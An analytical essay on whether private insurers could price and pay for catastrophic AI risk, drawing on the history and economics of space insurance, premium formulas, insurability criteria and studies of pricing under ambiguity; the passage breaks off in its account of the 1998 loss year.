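# Can private insurers price catastrophic AI risk? The evidence from space insurance

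## What space insurers sell and what AI insurers are asked to sell

Space insurance pays out when a rocket or satellite fails. Its customers are mostly companies that own communications satellites, along with the firms that build and launch them. The market is tiny by insurance industry standards. The broker Howden estimates worldwide premiums at about $600 million a year, according to Insurance Age's *Howden hires from Gallagher to target $600m space insurance market*. Insurers have sold this cover since the 1960s, and the machines they insure are expensive and hard to reach after lift-off.

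A company that trains the most capable AI models (a frontier developer) might one day cause far more harm than it could pay for. An insurer that stood to pay would have a reason to inspect the company's work, charge more for bad practice, or refuse cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) develops this idea and recommends a law that would make a few major developers buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a specialist insurer that they own jointly. Whether insurers could reduce the risk this way depends on what they are good at, and space insurance is one of the longest records of private insurers taking on a costly new technology.

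### One satellite, from the factory to old age

A communications satellite bound for geostationary orbit (GEO), about 36,000 km up, where it will stay above the same spot on the equator, might cost $300 million to replace, including a new launch. *Risk Management and Insurance Solutions for Space and Satellite Projects* (Schöffski and Wegener, 1999) describes the stages of insurance cover for such a satellite. Chaney and Hirano drew up much the same list twenty years later for the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit that advises the government.

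Ordinary property policies can cover the factory, and marine policies can cover the journey to the launch site. Pre-launch cover begins there, once the crew has unloaded and checked the satellite. It runs through storage, assembly on the rocket and fuelling, and ends when the launch can no longer be called off. For some rockets that is at ignition, and for the European Ariane it is a few seconds later, when the clamps release. In the late 1990s this cover cost less than 0.5% of the equipment's value, but serious accidents do happen before launch. On 28 May 2026 one of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets reportedly blew up at its launch complex during a routine engine test, according to Gallagher's *Space Insurance Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), a broker's newsletter.

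Launch cover is the expensive part, and insurers normally sell it as a single policy for three phases of the mission. The first is the ascent, which depends on the rocket and ends when the satellite separates from the last stage. In the second, the satellite fires its own engine to reach its final position. The third is months of commissioning, in which the satellite unfolds its solar panels and antennas, engineers test each system, and the satellite has to survive its first two eclipse periods, when the Earth's shadow cuts off the sunlight. The most common product, called "launch plus one", runs through the first year in orbit.

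A satellite lost after it separates from its rocket but before it enters service can cost insurers as much as one lost in an explosion. SpainSat NG-2, a military communications satellite, was still in its test phase when a high-speed particle damaged it beyond repair shortly after launch, according to Insurance News BD's *Space insurance market soars amid commercialization boom*. Gallagher's *Space insurance market update Q1 2026* (2026) reports that on 26 December 2025 the satellite's underwriters (the specialists who decide which risks an insurer takes, and on what terms) received notice of a potential loss on cover of more than $400 million.

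If our satellite gets through all this, its owner can buy in-orbit cover, usually renewing it every year. At renewal the insurer often asks for a "health certificate", a fresh assessment of the satellite's condition and of every fault so far. The amount of cover shrinks as the satellite ages. In-orbit cover costs far less than launch cover because the weak specimens have mostly failed already. Schöffski and Wegener give 1996 prices of 15.8% and 21.05% of the insured amount for two launch policies, against 1.55% and 2.68% for two satellites in orbit. (The dearer of those two, Arabsat 1C, did end as a total loss.)

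Losses at launch are nearly always total, but in orbit the bigger worry is partial loss, and the policy specifies in advance how to measure it. In one example in Schöffski and Wegener, the payout depends on how much fuel is left, which limits how long a satellite can hold its position. The insurer owes nothing if 97.5 kg or more remains, and the full amount if 50 kg or less remains. In between, the owner receives (97.5 − M) / 47.5 of the full amount, where M is the fuel left in kilograms. If our satellite had 70 kg left, its owner would collect about 58% of $300 million, or $174 million. If the damage is so bad that the owner has to replace the satellite anyway, insurers treat it as a "constructive total loss". They pay the full amount and take over the satellite or any revenue it can still earn.

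### How forty insurers share one rocket

No insurer wants to cover the whole $300 million, so the owner hires a specialist broker, who sends technical reports, contracts and financial details to up to 40 insurers around the world. For a large satellite, this happens between two years and six months before launch. The underwriters study the rocket, the satellite and the mission plan, often question the owner directly, and then bid. The broker assembles one policy from the bids, in which each insurer holds a share.

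Reinsurers are companies that insure insurers, taking on part of the risk in return for part of the premium. In the space market, reinsurers analysed no technical information themselves and relied on the underwriters' evaluation, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2002 Quarterly Launch Report* (2002) from the FAA, the US regulator of aviation and commercial launches. A large amount of money can therefore depend on the judgement of a few engineers.

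The $300 million is the sum insured, the most the policy can pay. If the rate is 10%, the premium (the price of the policy) is $30 million. If twenty insurers take 5% each, each one collects $1.5 million and could have to pay up to $15 million. An insurer that wants less risk can pass half its share to a reinsurer, which leaves it with $750,000 of premium and $7.5 million at risk.

Suppose further that insurers write ten such policies in a year and collect $300 million. Partial losses aside, each failure adds 100 percentage points to the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), so it is zero if all ten satellites work, 100% if one fails and 200% if two fail. The real market's loss ratio is nearly as volatile. By Gallagher's figures, the SpainSat NG-2 claim alone raised it from about 15% to about 75% in 2025. Even at 100%, insurers lose money on the underwriting, because premiums also have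 to pay for staff and brokers, although insurers earn something by investing the premiums while they hold them.

Capacity is the most that insurers together will put at risk on one launch, satellite or client. Brokers quote a theoretical figure, the sum of every insurer's maximum. Gallagher also gives a more useful figure, competitive capacity, which is the amount that underwriters will readily compete to cover. This was around $300 million early in 2026, so our satellite would use up all of it, and an untried design would get less. Even by the widest measure, the market's capacity is well under $1 billion, according to Sellers (2026) in *SpaceX's million-satellite license*.

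Policies also contain exclusions, clauses that remove named causes of loss from the cover. Schöffski and Wegener list the standard ones for launch cover: war, anti-satellite weapons, confiscation, radioactive contamination, electromagnetic interference and deliberate damage by the insured. If a missile hits our satellite, the owner gets nothing back for the $30 million it paid. In November 2026 the trade journalist Matthew Sellers reported in *Nukes in space! What could possibly go wrong?* that Western intelligence believed a nuclear-armed satellite could reach orbit within weeks, and noted that space insurance already excludes war.

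### Whose loss the policy pays for

All the cover described so far is first-party, meaning it pays for the policyholder's own losses. Third-party cover pays for harm the policyholder does to others. Space companies need it because a rocket can fall on a town, and US rules require licensed launch companies to carry it. But a different group of insurers provides it, so the FAA left it out of its review of the space market. The premiums, capacity and losses quoted for space insurance are therefore almost entirely first-party. Even within first-party cover, Schöffski and Wegener found no standard policy for the income an owner loses when a satellite fails.

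First-party cover with a fixed sum insured is comfortable to sell because both sides know the exact maximum payout when the underwriter signs. After a failure, they may argue about whether the policy applies or how much fuel is left, but they don't have to determine how many people the satellite hurt.

Third-party cover differs because the policy limit caps the insurer's loss but not the harm. If a company with a $500 million policy causes $10 billion of damage, the company owes the other $9.5 billion, and whatever it can't pay falls on the victims or the taxpayer. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Such a company has less reason to prevent the part of the harm it could never pay for.

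### What catastrophic AI risk means

Most AI failures cause losses of a size that insurers are used to. For example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that insurers can and should cover errors like this, along with leaked customer data and deleted code, all of which some policies already cover. They treat catastrophe separately and expect it to need new institutions.

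Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI harms others on a scale no single company could pay for. Insurers use "catastrophic" more broadly, for rare losses from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upwards, which includes the loss of SpainSat NG-2. AI researchers mean something closer to what Trout and colleagues call societal-scale risk, for which they suggest a threshold of $50 billion. That is more than eighty years of worldwide space premiums at today's volume. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb a loss in the low tens of billions, with strain, and that governments would have to cover most of any larger loss.

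Trout and colleagues list three kinds of scenario. The first is a mass-casualty weapon, where AI helps somebody make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear device. To indicate the scale of such a disaster, they cite an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. The second is the collapse of critical infrastructure, for instance after a wave of automated cyberattacks. This scenario has become more plausible. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave infrastructure providers early access so that they could patch their systems. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think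 this could end in human extinction. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no insurer can cover extinction, but they argue that covering smaller disasters with the same causes might make it less likely.

The main publisher of that study, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures AI agents, and Trout works there. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that critics point to the company's commercial interest. The same article describes the study's headline disaster, with about $100 billion in direct losses, as a scenario, not a forecast. It seems right to read all these numbers that way, because experts devised the scenarios and there is no claims data for any of them.

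### How good the comparison is

Space insurers are used to working with few past claims. Schöffski and Wegener counted about 150 insured events in ten years and concluded that every satellite project is a new risk, only partly comparable to earlier ones. Satellites also run unattended. Engineers can send them commands but can't open them up, and AI agents likewise act with limited or no human oversight. Space insurers also have few buyers. Customers ordered six geostationary satellites in 2024 and six in 2025, according to the broker's January newsletter (Gallagher, 2026), and insurers competed hard to insure them. Trout and colleagues expect the market for catastrophic AI cover to have few customers too, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

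The largest difference is between first-party and third-party cover. A satellite owner buys insurance to protect itself, whereas a frontier developer that bought catastrophe cover would be paying mainly to protect strangers, and would have less reason to want it. The next difference is the size of the possible loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent of one another and that the largest possible loss has a bound. A space policy meets the condition on size by contract, and the sum insured covers the owner's entire hardware loss. An AI policy could also cap the insurer's payout, but would then leave most of a catastrophe uncovered.

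AI also changes faster than satellites do. The length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, which means it grows about eightfold over a one-year policy. A satellite changes little in that time apart from wear, whereas an AI developer may replace its product several times. AI claims would also take longer to settle. Space insurers generally know within minutes whether a launch has failed and within a year whether the satellite works, while an AI developer and its customer could argue for years over who caused an accident.

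Unlike a satellite, an AI system can be run a thousand times on realistic tasks before it is insured, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such test results in place of the missing loss history. The other differences all make space easier to insure than AI. Where space insurers have failed, AI insurers should therefore expect at least as much trouble. Success in space is weaker evidence about AI, because it may have depended on the fixed sum insured or on hardware that stayed the same.

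### Three tests

The space record can be used to test whether insurers can price a risk and whether they can pay for the losses. Pricing the risk means charging more to insure a less reliable rocket or a more careless developer, and collecting enough in premiums over the years to cover the claims. Paying for the losses means that insurers and reinsurers have the money when a loss comes, and they must also still offer cover the year after.

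The third is care, meaning whether insured operators take more precautions than they would without a policy. They may not, because insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else pays for the loss. Insurers counter this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging less for safer practice, inspecting, and refusing bad risks. Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and a net hazard effect when they don't.

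Satellite owners and frontier AI developers differ most in how much reason they have to be careful without insurance. A satellite owner has strong reasons, since a failed satellite earns nothing. A frontier developer whose model harms strangers may bear only part of the damage. Trout argues that insurers can improve matters most in such cases, where accidents are catastrophic and hit people who are not customers. But ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so he thinks governments would have to require the cover.

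## How an insurer prices a loss that has rarely or never happened

An insurer has to collect enough premium to cover its expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by the amount it would pay. It also has to cover expenses, such as brokers' commissions and engineers' salaries. And it needs to reward investors, whose capital it holds in reserve because claims in a bad year can be several times the average. As a formula, the premium P is

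P = (p × L + c × K) / (1 − e)

Here p is the chance of a claim, L is the payout, K is the capital the insurer holds against the policy, c is the yearly return investors want on that capital, and e is the share of the premium that goes to expenses. For the largest policies, K can matter much more than p, even though p is hard to estimate when there are few or no past losses to count.

### A life table for satellites

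Actuaries, the specialists who estimate claims for insurers, normally get p by counting past losses. A life insurer knows what share of 70-year-olds die each year. Around 2000, the actuaries Gould and Linden built the same kind of table for satellites in *Estimating Satellite Insurance Liabilities*, on the grounds that satellites fail in much the same pattern as people die. About 7% failed at launch, which they compared to birth. Of those that reached a usable orbit, roughly 5% failed wholly or partly in their first six to twelve months. The risk then stayed low for years and rose again as satellites neared the end of their design life.

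The model's failure rates are based on every satellite that had reached orbit since 1980. The rate for each year of life is the number of satellites that failed in that year divided by the number still working when it began. The chance that a new satellite fails in its fourth year, for example, is the chance that it survives the first three multiplied by the fourth year's rate. The model assumes that 40% of failures in orbit are total losses and that the other 60% cost 15%, 30% or 45% of the sum insured, with equal probability. It then simulates every satellite in an insurer's portfolio thousands of times, which gives a spread of possible results from very profitable years to ruinous ones. Because it simulates each satellite separately, it cannot represent one fault that strikes several at once.

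These figures are enough to price the $300 million satellite from the previous section for its launch and first year. The launch contributes an expected loss of 7% of the sum insured. The 93% of satellites that survive it face a 5% chance of a failure, and the average failure costs 58% of the sum insured, which adds 2.7%. The total expected loss is therefore about 9.7%, or $29 million. According to Gould and Linden, buyers in 1999 could negotiate rates of 7%. Insurers who agreed to that rate were charging less than the claims they should have expected, even before the cost of brokers and engineers.

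The launch figure depends on a lot of judgement. For each rocket, Gould and Linden looked at failures over the last five years, the last ten years and its whole history, and they pooled related models. Even the most popular rockets had flown too rarely for their records to carry much weight by normal actuarial standards. The records of new rockets were even less useful. The raw records gave failure rates of 100% for the American Delta III and 25% for the European Ariane 5. The two actuaries thought these rates were unrealistic, since both rockets came from respected manufacturers who would fix the faults. After consulting underwriters who knew the rockets, they lowered the rates, then scaled the figures for all rockets to match the overall historical failure rate. The next year an Ariane 5 upper stage failed and cost insurers $150 million, according to the FAA, but one more failure can't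 show whether their estimate was too low.

The FAA reported in 2002 that a new rocket usually needed three or four successful launches before insurers would cover it on reasonable terms. The Atlas 5 and the Delta 4 had not yet had that many, and a broker expected insurance on them to cost 12% to 15% of the launch price.

### What a clean record proves

Four successful flights are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose that before the first flight an underwriter considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After n successes and no failures, the estimated chance that the next flight fails is 1/(n + 2). That is 17% after four successes and about 1% after a hundred.

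Underwriters could be more generous because they didn't start from ignorance. If they start from the 7% average for all rockets and give it as much weight as ten flights, their estimate after four successes is 0.7/14, or 5%. Starting from ignorance, they would estimate 17% from the same four flights. This seems to be how the rule of thumb could work. A new rocket is similar to earlier rockets whose failure rate is known, so a few flights are enough to check that it isn't much worse than they are. Nobody has a comparable average failure rate for AI catastrophes.

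A more cautious method is to ask which failure rates the record rules out. If the true yearly chance of a disaster is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, and so statisticians call the result the rule of three. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, an insurer would need 3,000 years without a disaster. (The exact version for four successful launches leaves failure rates as high as 53% in play.)

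Years of operation by different companies can be added together, so ten frontier developers could accumulate 3,000 years in three centuries. This works only if their accidents are independent and the technology stays the same, but each developer replaces its main product several times a year.

Test runs are much quicker to collect, as Trout and colleagues point out. If testers run an AI system 3,000 times on realistic tasks without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. But customers may run a popular system millions of times a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean thousands of failures daily. Testing can supply p for ordinary errors, such as a wrong refund or a faulty line of code. For a catastrophe that might happen once in billions of runs, testers can only look for warning signs and guess how often one would lead to a catastrophe.

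### When capital costs more than the risk

A satellite insurer needs little capital for each policy because it can expect most launches to succeed or fail independently. Suppose it has a $15 million share of each of thirty launches in a year, and each launch has a 10% chance of total failure. It would owe $450 million if all thirty failed, but the chance of more than eight failures is only about 0.2%, so $120 million is enough to cover claims in almost any year. Premiums cover the expected claims of $45 million, which leaves $75 million to raise as capital, or $2.5 million per launch. If we assume investors want a return of 10% a year, that capital costs $250,000 per launch, and the expected loss is $1.5 million. If we also assume that expenses are 15% of the premium, the formula gives a rate of just under 14%. Gould and Linden report that some underwriters in 1999 thought they needed about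 15% to make a profit.

Suppose a frontier developer buys $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, though only for the ordinary failures of AI agents. The expected annual loss is $100 million if the yearly odds of a full claim are 1 in 100, and $1 million if they are 1 in 10,000. But with only one policy, there are no other premiums to pay the claim from, so the insurer has to keep almost the whole $10 billion available. If holding that capital costs 10% a year, the insurer pays about $1 billion a year whichever odds are right.

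The first row of this table shows the result without expenses. The other rows show the result if the insurer can spread the risk and hold less capital.

| Capital held | Premium at odds of 1 in 100 | Premium at odds of 1 in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1,100 million | $1,001 million | 1.1 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $101 million | 2 |
| $100 million | $110 million | $11 million | 10 |

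In the first row, a developer that is a hundred times more likely to cause a disaster pays only about 10% more. Insurance priced this way does poorly on the third test in the previous section, whether it makes operators more careful, because a developer that cut its risk by 99% would save less than a tenth of its premium. If reinsurers around the world each took a small share of the policy and held it alongside hurricane and earthquake risks, they would need far less capital, and the premium would depend more on the developer's risk. But the riskier developer would pay ten times as much as the safer one only if capital fell to 1% of the limit. Spreading the risk also helps only if an AI catastrophe doesn't cause large losses in the reinsurers' other business at the same time.

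The table assumes that capital doesn't depend on the odds. In practice it may, because some insurers choose a maximum acceptable chance of insolvency and hold just enough capital to stay below it. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) calls this a safety-first rule. Suppose an insurer accepts a 1 in 200 chance of insolvency each year, and the $10 billion policy is the only thing that could ruin it. If it puts the odds of a claim at 1 in 100, it has to hold the full $10 billion. If it puts them at 1 in 10,000, the rule doesn't require any capital for the policy, and the premium could fall from $1.1 billion to $1 million. The price then depends almost entirely on whether the estimate is above or below 1 in 200, and no one has the 600 years without a claim that the rule of three would require to show that it is below. At the lower premium, the insurer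 would also hold no capital for the policy to pay the victims of a disaster.

Kunreuther and colleagues report that earthquake insurance in the United States had been profitable up to the early 1990s, but most insurers were still reluctant to sell it widely because they thought one severe earthquake could bankrupt them and many of their competitors. Estimated property damage from a major earthquake near Los Angeles or San Francisco was around $45 billion.

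### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can take on a risk. Five are actuarial. Losses should happen at random and often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency. The average loss should be moderate, and insurers should be able to survive the largest possible loss. Customers shouldn't know far more about the risk than insurers do (information asymmetry). Two criteria concern the market, where premiums should be affordable to customers and limits high enough to make the cover worth buying. The last two require the cover to be consistent with public policy and permitted by law.

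*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies these criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They wrote it for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. The table compares their assessment with a rough one of a single communications satellite.

| Criterion | One GEO satellite | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
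|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Mostly accidents | Hard to judge without systematic validation |
| Largest possible loss | The sum insured | Violated: faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Large, but known in advance | Violated: high, with few past cases to estimate it from |
| Frequency of losses | About 7% at launch, from few launches | Little data now, enough expected in the medium term |
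| Information asymmetry | Owner hands over technical reports | Violated: insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | Affordable for most commercial owners | Possibly too expensive for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Usually enough for one satellite | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | No obvious conflict | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
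| Legal permissibility | Permitted, though US export rules can keep data from foreign insurers | Copyright, liability and AI law still changing |

In their summary, Jia and colleagues write that the three violated criteria "stand out", and all three are actuarial. The think tank CSIS finds some difficulty with five more criteria and almost none with one other. The key judgments at the front of CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) mistakenly list loss frequency instead of average loss, but its later analysis has the right three.

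Two of the three violations correspond to terms in the premium formula, since the largest possible loss determines K and the average loss is L. To show how widely L varies for AI, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Information asymmetry affects p, since an insurer that can't examine a customer's safeguards can't tell whether the customer's risk is high or low.

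Jia and colleagues call their assessment inherently subjective. It covers only the risks businesses take on by using generative AI, and leaves harm to society for a separate study. Catastrophes would do worse on the same assessment. Jia and colleagues expect frequency to become easier to estimate as losses accumulate, but for AI catastrophes that would require several to happen first.

### What underwriters charge when the odds are in doubt

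If an insurer has no good estimate of p, it could use its best guess and charge accordingly. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers to find out whether insurers do this. They first sorted risks by whether experts agree on the probability and the size of the loss. Life and car insurance are well understood on both counts. Satellites have a known loss but an ambiguous probability, meaning that data are scarce or experts disagree. Earthquakes and leaking underground fuel tanks are uncertain on both counts.

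AI catastrophes belong in the same group as earthquakes, but a policy with a fixed limit would put them with satellites from the insurer's point of view.

All three groups in the survey recommended considerably higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous or the loss uncertain, and some volunteered that they would rather not insure such risks at all. One actuary priced a $100,000 loss with a 35% probability twice. With an agreed probability the price was $35,000, exactly the expected loss. With an ambiguous one, the actuary multiplied by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the sum, and asked for $43,750. Another, given an ambiguous 1% chance of losing the same amount, started from the expected loss of $1,000, multiplied by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. (That second multiplier may partly be for expenses, since it is what an insurer would use to keep claims at 70% of premiums.)

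An earlier questionnaire tested the effects of ambiguity and correlated losses on prices. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked actuaries to imagine advising a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The probability of a breakdown was either well established or ambiguous, and breakdowns were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that all the machines failed or none did. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices for ambiguous probabilities, and higher prices again for correlated breakdowns.

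Charging extra for ambiguity can make sense. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a claim at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally. For a single policy, this is the same as a 20% chance, but for a hundred independent policies the total number of claims is harder to predict. If the insurer knew the chance was 20%, it would expect about 20 claims, give or take 4. With the experts in disagreement, it should prepare for either about 10 claims or about 30. Selling more policies doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the same mistake affects them all. When losses are perfectly correlated, however, ambiguity should make no difference under the standard theory of rational choice, yet the actuaries still charged extra for it.

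Competition gives insurers another reason to add a margin. The lowest bid tends to win the business, and the lowest bidder has often underestimated the risk. A firm that knows this should raise its price more when experts disagree more. People inside the firm also have reasons to add a margin. An actuary has to justify a price to an underwriter, an underwriter has to answer to executives, and a manager whose company fails suffers more than its investors, who own shares in many companies. Kunreuther and colleagues also warn that these margins can accumulate, because an underwriter may not realise that the actuary's figure already includes one. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25%, the price would nearly double.

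The effect seems to be strongest for unlikely losses, the kind that matter here. In a series of experiments reported in *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked professional actuaries and other economically sophisticated people to set prices both as insurers and as customers. In both roles, they were wary of ambiguity when a loss was unlikely and less wary as it became more probable. Insurers were warier than customers, so for some risks the seller asks for more than the buyer will pay.

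The prices in these studies were hypothetical, though, and the questionnaire respondents faced no competition. In 1999, the odds of a satellite loss were ambiguous, yet insurers sold cover for less than the expected loss. So ambiguity doesn't always make insurance expensive. Without a firm estimate, insurers may overcharge when they are frightened and undercharge when they are competing for business.

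### Scenarios in place of data

Insurers have often sold cover for new technologies before they had good data. Jia and colleagues point to the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, which were narrow and had very low limits until insurers learned more. They want insurers to treat AI the same way, using pilot products and simulated losses instead of waiting for perfect data. Some have started, including Munich Re, which covers the underperformance of AI systems at a price based on the insured model's error rate. This approach works when losses happen often enough to provide data and are small enough for the insurer to survive.

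Terrorism is a closer precedent for catastrophe. Before September 2001, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*, actuaries and underwriters neither charged for terrorism in their standard commercial policies nor excluded it. They had a warning in 1993, when terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers now use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible events and the damage each would do. The models supply a value for p based on very few extreme events. The usual pricing methods don't account for that weakness, according to *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which proposes grading sets of probabilities by how much confidence they deserve.

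Underwriters of AI risk are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI risk and concluded, as quoted by CSIS, that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose making those opinions more systematic by having the US government collect insurers' loss estimates for imagined AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme that requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover and pays most of the losses above a threshold. Once a year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates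 of the crash and asks insurers to assume that the cloud service is back within a week.

The exercise has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Estimates suggest that more than 700 took part in 2017, while 57 firms joined a comparable exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Total losses for one hypothetical attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.

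Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could be much larger than terrorist attacks, even global, and that one could set off others. They reply that a bioweapon or cyberattack does the same kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers already know how to estimate much of it. That is a fair answer on the size of the loss, but the exercise, as they describe it, doesn't estimate how likely the attack is. They also hope that underwriters' discipline would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, and it is hard to see how a cost estimate could do that without the probability of each disaster.

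Knowing whether a disaster would cost $50 billion or $200 billion doesn't help an insurer price the $10 billion policy, because it would pay $10 billion either way. The loss estimates would be more useful to a government deciding how much of a disaster it might have to pay for, and to insurers working out how many of their policies a single event could affect. Even then, an insurer that excludes AI from its policies could truthfully report a loss close to zero, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied for such exclusions in 2026.

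The Treasury could also ask insurers for the odds of a loss. Their answers would probably vary widely, but a published range would be better than a private guess, and it would show how much of a high premium was a charge for uncertainty. The Treasury checks the terrorism figures each year against similar estimates from the states, which can show that the two groups disagree but not that both are wrong.

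## Losses, exits and price rises in space insurance, 1965 to 2026

Several times since the 1960s, space insurers have collected too little in premiums, paid heavy claims, raised their prices and then slowly lowered them again, a pattern known as the underwriting cycle. Insurers call the market hard when rates are high and capacity is scarce, and soft when cover is cheap and plentiful. Most of the figures here come from brokers and trade journalists, who count in different ways. The size of a claim can also change for years after a satellite fails.

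### Early Bird and Satcom 3

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers called syndicates share risks, sold the first space policy in April 1965, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The policy covered Intelsat I, nicknamed Early Bird, the first communications satellite in geosynchronous orbit, but only against damage before launch.

Insurers were cautious when they began covering launches in 1968. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite the risks, insuring satellites is a lively business* gives the first rate as 20% of the sum insured, and the policies did not cover the first failure. As more satellites flew, underwriters dropped that exclusion and began refunding part of the premium after a successful launch. By 1977 the real price was as low as 6%. Prices fell even though, according to the FAA's *Update of the Space and Launch Insurance Industry* (1998), many insured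 rockets failed in the late 1960s and early 1970s and underwriters lost heavily.

In 1979 controllers at the American electronics company RCA signalled the Satcom 3 satellite to fire the motor that would take it to its final orbit, and permanently lost contact with it. Insurers owed $77 million, more than all the space premiums they had ever collected. By 1981 total premiums still came to no more than $60 million, while total claims had passed $120 million.

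The first quotes after the loss were around 30%, and some underwriters left the market. But within about two years the rate for a satellite of average value, some $70 million, had fallen back to roughly 12%, at a time when the failure rate had averaged 15%.

### Seven satellites in 1984 and 1985

In February 1984 the crew of the space shuttle Challenger released two communications satellites, Westar VI and Palapa B2. Each satellite's motor failed, leaving both far below their intended orbits. The insurers took ownership of the satellites and prompted NASA to retrieve them, which the crew of the shuttle Discovery did that November. The insurers hoped that a rescue would hold down the price of launch insurance, which had already risen steeply, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). *On-orbit satellite servicing, insurance and lessons of Palapa B2 and Westar 6* (Parker, 2015) describes the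 space insurer Jim Barrett as overjoyed.

Ten months later, in September 1985, Barrett announced that International Technology Underwriters (INTEC), the specialist Washington insurer he led as president, would no longer insure any communications satellite until it was working in orbit. The industry had just lost three satellites in a week. Barrett counted more than $500 million in claims against insurers on seven satellites since February 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurer of Satellites Curbs Underwriting*.

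By 1986 space insurers had paid out about $300 million more than they had collected since 1982, according to the FAA. Gould and Linden put 1986 premiums at only about $150 million. Underwriters raised launch insurance rates above 30%. Some satellite operators chose to self-insure, bearing their own losses instead of buying a policy, and the cost of cover kept others out of the business. Insurers didn't earn back the losses until 1991, by which time launch rates had fallen to between 15% and 20%.

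### The cheap years

Profits drew new money into the market. The most cover an owner could buy for one launch rose from $150 million in 1987 to between $800 million and $1 billion by early 1998, according to the FAA. The number of major insured launches also rose, from 18 in 1990 to 35 in 1997. Gould and Linden put premiums at $1,028 million in 1997, well above what space insurers collect today even before adjusting for inflation.

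In 1996 space insurers collected $811 million in premiums and paid $565 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%, but the FAA pointed out that one or two more failed launches could have wiped out the difference.

Large customers negotiated favourable rates. In 1995 Intelsat, which ran an international satellite network, insured ten launches in one $2 billion package and paid less than 9% for each of its seven Ariane flights, when the usual Ariane rate was about 17%. In January 1998 the satellite operator PanAmSat arranged a $4 billion package, the largest until then, at about 14.5%. It covered eight launches and three more years in orbit for 18 existing PanAmSat satellites. Two of the rockets, the American Delta 3 and the Japanese H-2A, had never flown, and Ariane 5 had not yet had a fully successful flight. Later that year the first Delta 3 failed and destroyed Galaxy 10, one of the insured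 satellites.

Insurers were also covering satellites for longer. In 1995 a launch policy could include the first six months in orbit, and by 1998 five years was common.

Launch insurance rates fell to a low of about 7% in 1998 or 1999, but sources disagree on the rate for 1998. The FAA's 2002 review, using figures from the broker Willis Inspace, gives an average of 7% for that year. Its 1998 review, using interviews by a trade association, gives June rates of 15% to 17% for the Atlas, Delta and Ariane 4 rockets and 20% to 25% for Russian and Chinese ones. Gould and Linden give 16% for 1997, 11% for 1998 and 7% for 1999, and their figures are probably the most reliable. Prices were falling so fast that a June figure could be out of date by winter, and the largest buyers never paid the quoted rates.

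### The correction of 1998 to 2002

Insurers received 27 claims for 1998, worth more than $1.7 billion, against $950 million in premiums, according to FlightGlobal (1999). Gould and Linden later reported $1.9 billion in claims and $860 million in premiums. The loss ratio was therefore between about 180% and 220%.

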